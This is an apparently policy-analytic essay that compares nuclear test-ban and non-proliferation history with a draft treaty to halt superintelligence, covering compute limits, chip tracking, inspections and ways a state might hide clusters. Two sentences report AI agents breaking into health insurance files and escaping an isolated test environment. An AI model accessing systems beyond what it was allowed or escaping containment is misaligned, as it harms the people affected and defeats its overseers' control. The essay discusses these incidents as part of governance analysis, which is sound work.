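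Many American officials had little interest in a deal either. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and the bomb seemed the best answer to the large Soviet army in Europe. Officials also expected the monopoly to last, so they saw less to gain by trading it away. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two of the government's leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came five years after their warning and still surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

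Zaidi and Dafoe think that even capable and willing negotiators would have faced the more basic problem that any inspections thorough enough for Washington would have been too intrusive for Moscow. Inspectors would have needed enough freedom to confirm that no secret bomb factory existed anywhere in the Soviet Union, and they would have seen the country's defences and weaknesses along the way. Stalin considered that an unacceptable danger. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it, and doubt that anything short of radically different circumstances would have changed the result. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

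These explanations suggest different approaches to AI. If Baruch was the problem, Washington and Beijing need better diplomats. If Stalin was, a deal depends mostly on whether China's leaders want one. If inspection was, even two willing governments would need a way to check each other without revealing much else. Inspection is the most useful problem to work on now, because technical experts can try to develop methods before leaders agree on anything.

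Secrecy had also done some harm before the talks began. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over control. They did not, but Soviet spies told Moscow anyway, so the secrecy gave little protection against the Soviet Union and can't have made Stalin more trusting. Bohr's approach might have failed too, because Stalin saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to get American knowledge.

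### Castle Bravo and Nehru's standstill proposal

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat that was outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 men aboard developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

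On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" in a speech to parliament. He wanted the nuclear powers to stop at least their test explosions, even if they kept making and storing bombs until a larger agreement was reached. He also asked them to tell the public what they knew about the weapons' effects, and urged countries without the bomb to press for a halt.

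The British government decided to build the new weapon too. On 13 April, eleven days after Nehru's speech, Churchill told a committee of ministers that he wanted the cabinet to authorise a British hydrogen bomb. In June his military chiefs warned that the United States might start a "forestalling" war against the Soviet Union, and argued that a Britain with its own hydrogen bomb could be "on terms" with both. The cabinet approved the bomb in July. Britain, like India, feared what the superpowers might do, but it had the scientists and factories to seek influence by building a hydrogen bomb of its own.

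### From the call to the treaty

None of the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1954. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came more than nine years later, after public opinion, the powers' military needs and what they were willing to leave out of a ban had changed.

Ordinary people had learned that fallout could reach them. Scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's bones and teeth. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Some 4,000 protesters set out from London that April for Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston.

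The nuclear powers also had less to lose by stopping tests. By the end of 1957, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs. The July 1958 agreement gave Britain American weapon information that it might otherwise have needed its own tests to obtain. According to ICAAD's history, Eisenhower sought closer ties with allies as he took up test ban negotiations.

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 160 to 170 land stations, along with some ships, could detect all but fairly small explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating that autumn and stopped testing from early November, without a treaty or inspectors. France, which was not part of the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and must have prepared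 to do so while the moratorium was still in force. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet resumption.

Talks on a complete ban had stalled over underground tests, which instruments couldn't always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and the Soviets feared spying. By early 1963 the Soviets had offered two or three inspections a year, and the Americans had reduced their demand to seven. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both leaders want an agreement more, but the two sides still couldn't agree on inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks, and the three powers signed it on 5 August 1963.

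The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could detect the others' tests with its own equipment. It permitted underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the border. It didn't limit how many bombs countries could make, store or deploy, and any member could withdraw with three months' notice. France and China didn't sign, and both tested in the atmosphere afterwards, China until 1980.

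The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty sharply reduced fallout, which was what frightened families had most wanted, but testing continued underground. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests that countries have carried out took place underground. India, which had signed the treaty, exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974.

Nehru's contribution to the treaty is hard to measure. India had no leverage to make the superpowers stop testing, and they agreed to a limited ban only when it suited them. But within five weeks of the Castle Bravo test, he had proposed dealing with tests separately from the rest of disarmament, as the treaty eventually did. A country without the technology may have the most influence by proposing a modest measure early, which stronger countries can adopt when their interests change. With AI, there may be less time to wait for that change, because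 a model can fall behind the frontier in months.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) defends comparing the present American lead in AI to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though he admits the comparison is imperfect. He wants the United States and China to stop the spread of models as capable as Claude Mythos, as governments tried to do with nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspectors check civil nuclear sites. He thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack.

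The history only weakly supports Ferguson's advice. By his own account, the Soviet Union didn't feel ready to discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up. In 1946 it responded to its vulnerability to an American attack by building a bomb as quickly as it could, and China might well do the same. Ferguson also believes that Truman's government showed more restraint than today's, which would make it harder for Beijing to trust an American offer.

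In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects the comparison because plutonium is hard to get, whereas AI consists of math and code, which are easy to find. Wildeford and Delaney, in their case against MAIM, reject only the parallel with nuclear deterrence. Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences, but still use the nuclear case to study how officials behave when a powerful technology appears, rather than to predict how AI will turn out.

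Andreessen is right that AI is easier to copy than the bomb. Britain sent scientists to the American bomb laboratory and still took almost six years to test a bomb after deciding to build one. Soviet spies obtained a great deal of information, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals an AI model needs only enough chips to run it. Training a new model takes far more chips, so controls on chips could slow new projects roughly as scarce uranium did, but they would do much less to limit the use of stolen or published models.

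Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments owned and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades. Governments can cut off foreign access in either case. Congress ended cooperation with Britain by passing a law, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped foreign access to Anthropic's models with a single order. But private ownership makes a halt in development harder. Truman could have stopped making bombs without bankrupting anyone, while a president who stopped the training of new models would face companies, investors and employees who could lose a lot. Even in 1946, when the nuclear industry hardly existed, Baruch changed the American plan partly, it seems, to protect private business.

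The civilian value of AI makes a pause harder. In the 1940s people hoped atomic energy would bring cheap electricity and new medicines, but its economic value was still uncertain. A ban on test explosions took nothing away from consumers. Hospitals, banks and programmers already use AI every day. A pause could let them keep using existing models, but they would go without any improvements the next model might bring.

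Nuclear tests were also much easier to detect than AI training. The United States detected the first Soviet test and announced it within four weeks, although Moscow had said nothing. A company can train a dangerous model without leaving any comparable trace outside its data centres. In this respect, AI training resembles underground nuclear tests, which governments left out of the 1963 test ban because they couldn't agree on inspections. If governments made a similar compromise on AI, they might ban the release of certain models, which anyone can observe, but leave companies free to develop them internally, which is the source of the danger in *AI 2027*.

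Nuclear and AI accidents have both given outsiders a reason to object unrelated to envy of the leading country, but the danger from AI is harder to demonstrate. Castle Bravo harmed Japanese fishermen who had no part in the arms race, and OpenAI's agent got into Australian health insurance files in June 2026. Doctors could examine the fishermen and chemists could measure the ash, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the risk of AI accidents is more subtle, depends more on theory and can sound fantastic. A government that doubts the theory can dismiss one break-in as an ordinary computer fault.

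The nuclear powers could also protect bystanders by moving their tests underground, which preserved almost all of the military benefit. AI developers can run risky tests on isolated computers, but OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment in July 2026. If a system can escape, isolating it does not contain it the way rock contains fallout. Developers would have to find reliable containment or stop the work, and the nuclear powers did not accept a sacrifice that large in 1963.

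## What a treaty to stop superintelligence would contain

A treaty to stop superintelligence would face the same inspection problem as the 1963 test ban, because companies train models inside closed buildings. Drafters mostly try to solve this by monitoring chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier for inspectors to find than a new idea because they are expensive, come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity.

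*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty would stop superintelligence development until it could proceed safely, possibly for decades. The researchers work at MIRI, whose *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium above a set amount of computing. Both are researchers' proposals, and governments are not negotiating either.

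The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the accused state says it only wanted a better chatbot.

### Who would decide

Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first, and perhaps the only, members of an Executive Council, whose decisions would have to be unanimous. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and update the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

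Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The treaty therefore has to start with the United States and China and eventually cover every country.

The Council could amend the treaty without other members' votes, so Norway, for example, might join a ban above one limit and later be bound by a lower one. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a separate arrangement. It already accepts IAEA nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the drafters suggest that it accept chip inspections in the same way.

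### Limits on training

The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that computers perform while training a model. The upper limit is 10^24 FLOP.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval required |
| A new model, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
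| A new model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts below the amount of computing used to train the leading AI models of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues want the limit to leave a margin because better methods make models more capable for the same amount of computing. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set its limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

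The treaty's drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The treaty would let people keep using existing models. If governments signed it in 2027, those models would include GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, so the treaty would freeze AI at a more dangerous level than the drafters knew in 2025.

### Counting the chips

The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared buildings that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Each country would update a list of its clusters every 90 days. It would need permission to move chips, and a broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors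 would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

A member state other than the United States or China could declare five data centres but hide 1,000 H100s at an aluminium smelter. The chips would use about 0.7 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out at a smelter that uses hundreds. Satellites would probably miss them too. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding them through sales records, which might show 1,000 chips that the state hadn't declared. If the state had bought the chips from smugglers, inspectors would depend on informants in the smuggling trade or an employee willing to talk.

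| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | What Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to foreign inspectors, besides the state's own reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Satellites, electricity data, sales records, site inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, site inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
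| 100 | 117 days | The same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

The drafters based these ratings on judgement rather than a trial. They think intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, are unsure about one of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The hidden cluster could exceed the computing limit in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to use 100 times the limit. Inspectors would therefore have years to find it before it became dangerous. A larger cluster would leave them less time. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the Chinese government gathered 10,000 of those in one hidden place, it could reach 100 times the limit in about four months.

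### Monitoring data centres

Operators could also break the treaty at a declared data centre, because chips that run existing models can train new ones. Inspectors would stay on site, install cameras, and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a job the operator had declared to see whether the results matched.

With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require operators to connect the chips with slow cables, so that the data centre could serve users but not train models. This is probably the most reliable check, because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. A method for training over slow connections would defeat it, so the draft bans research on such methods.

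Features built into the chips could let inspectors monitor them remotely, but Scher and colleagues think versions that could resist a capable state are two to five years away. Until then, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify. The draft allows less intrusive checks in buildings that hold secrets, such as military data centres, so a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to use one.

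Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group, describes a different design, a "hardwired pause", that would rely less on inspectors. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Governments would gradually retire the old chips, and the researchers think the pause could last a decade or more. But the old chips could still train models until they were gone, so governments would need much of the monitoring in MIRI's proposal until then.

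### Following the researchers

Limits on computing would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the ban would no longer stop it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress.

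The draft therefore restricts training and also research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scientists could still work on AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

Inspectors would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track where they were employed, and place auditors in some organisations. This is feasible because the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are essential. But the interviews would be weak evidence, because a researcher whose government was cheating would have to lie or risk punishment, and the draft lets that government observe the interview. The drafters rate interviews as only somewhat useful for checking another state. They trust whistleblowers more, and would have members offer them and their families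 asylum.

Nobody can yet detect AI progress that takes little computing power. Three researchers testing an idea on ordinary computers would not use unusual amounts of electricity or make suspicious purchases. If the idea worked, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could do the work of 7,000. Inspectors might find out only when someone used the method in a monitored training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would fail if someone succeeded in building a new kind of AI that needed far less computing power. They also doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

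### From suspicion to inspection

Suppose an engineer at the smelter tells a neighbouring country about the chips. The neighbour would do better to ask the Council directly for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, than to ask the state for an explanation. The state would have five days to explain, which would give it time to load 125 servers, with eight chips each, onto lorries. If the United States and China both agreed to an inspection, the state would have 24 hours to open the smelter, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

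If inspectors found the chips, the Council could order closer monitoring, require the state to give them up or call for sanctions. This process could work well against a small country that neither leading power wanted to protect.

It would not work if the smelter were in China, because the Council must be unanimous and China could veto the inspection. The Soviet Union could have blocked punishment in a similar way under the system that Baruch wanted to change in 1946. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no member has ever requested one.

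The drafters expect the United States and China to check each other mainly through their own intelligence services. If American intelligence found the smelter and China refused an inspection, Washington could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These would allow any member with credible evidence to sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the building. Unless time was short, the member would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to announce what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

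This resembles MAIM with written rules. Scher and colleagues argue that clear rules would deter cheating and make the threat harder to abuse. But a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might retaliate despite its promise not to. The attacker would also judge its own evidence, which could be wrong, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. As a Council member, the attacker could then block the Council from condemning the attack.

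### Leaving the treaty

A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it.

These terms are much stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice to withdraw. They might be enforceable against a country with a few imported clusters, but the United States would have to dismantle most of its AI industry, and nobody could force it to. The drafters mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the treaty text.

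### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections of their civil nuclear sites. In return, they can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The AI draft offers a similar bargain, in which members could buy and use AI chips under supervision while outsiders would normally be refused them.

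The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But watching declared sites has limits. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

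The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states low, which is a good record for a weapons treaty, but Scher and colleagues consider even one failure unacceptable for superintelligence. Nuclear inspectors also have an easier quantity to measure. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

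The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments couldn't prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected in 1989 and described it to the British. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

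Satellites could not show what scientists were doing inside a building that might have been making vaccines. Detecting secret AI research is more like this problem than like nuclear inspection, which supports the drafters' emphasis on whistleblowers. But Pasechnik came forward 14 years after the convention took effect. At the rate of progress the drafters cite, the computing needed for a dangerous model would fall sharply in much less time than that.

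### A treaty without Washington and Beijing

Middle powers might try to start a treaty without the two leading countries. One proposed agreement would use the monitoring rules in MIRI's draft and add ways to press other countries to join. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a non-member's research crossed an agreed line, all members would impose the same penalty. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members would claim a right to self-defence.

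The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population, so that the first signatories would not face American retaliation with only a few partners. The EU and India together would come close to meeting both conditions. The 20 countries that first signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control have well under a tenth of the world's population.

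The proposal assumes that access to middle powers' markets and supply chains is important enough to change American or Chinese policy, and that the treaty's members would stay united. The United States could try to divide them by offering one country access to its best models and threatening another with tariffs. Heavy penalties for leaving might help keep members in the treaty, but they would also discourage countries from joining.

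The coalition's strongest asset would be ASML's lithography machines and the German mirrors inside them. An article from Bond University reports signs that middle powers are preparing for a less reliable Washington. *Challenges to Chokepoints* cautions that nobody has empirically tested how much influence middle powers can gain by controlling such supplies. The Netherlands and Germany have both joined Pax Silica, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*. That supports the cautious view, though the Pax Silica declaration isn't binding and both countries could still change course.

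The coalition would also have to form early, because a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept even complete isolation for a chance of total victory. But at that stage, fewer governments would be frightened enough to join.

Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers instead help the United States compete with China and use its need for their help to bargain for a better position. This plan is less demanding for them and might bring them a share of the benefits. But it would speed up the American project, so it would not protect them if the United States lost control of its AI.

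### Building an off switch first

Governments that don't want to stop now could still prepare to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and equipment that states would need to monitor and stop frontier AI. A Halt would be a later decision to use it. The paper compares this option with three others:

| Option | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
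|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| An American national project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage, as in MAIM | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who made the ratings, also worked on the draft treaty, so the ratings are not independent support for it. The low rating for risk of war depends on the halt working. If Washington thought Beijing was secretly breaking it, the risk could be as high as under MAIM.

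A government that doubts the danger could accept an Off Switch more easily than a halt, because it would give up some secrecy but could keep developing AI. The longer it waited, though, the less the switch would achieve. Once a model can cause a disaster just by running, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as stop new training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not yet obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence much by themselves. That was before Mythos, and governments signing an agreement now would have to check whether it was still true.

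### Power, lost benefits and timing

The treaty would give two governments authority over most of the world's AI chips, and states would track researchers and decide what they could study. The drafters admit that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a strong answer for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, but less convincing for someone who thinks it is decades away, because the surveillance would begin immediately.

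The treaty would also delay better general-purpose AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence.

Some researchers hope to shorten the pause by having AI work out how to control superintelligence. The drafters answer that an AI capable enough to solve that problem might be too capable to trust. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving such problems over several years and broadly agree on how to control superintelligence. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either could block the other from resuming development.

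Some politicians want such a treaty, though the most immediate objection is that neither government does. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and require Britain to seek an international ban. Four days later, the American senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty at their coming summit, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI*. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders presented a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently.

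Public opinion has moved further than policy towards slowing AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But people who want slower development because they worry about jobs or electricity prices may not support foreign inspectors in American data centres.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. It suggests that the United States and China start by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would test inspections together and negotiate binding limits. By late November 2026, the two countries had agreed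 to set up a channel for incidents but had announced no plan to notify each other of training runs.
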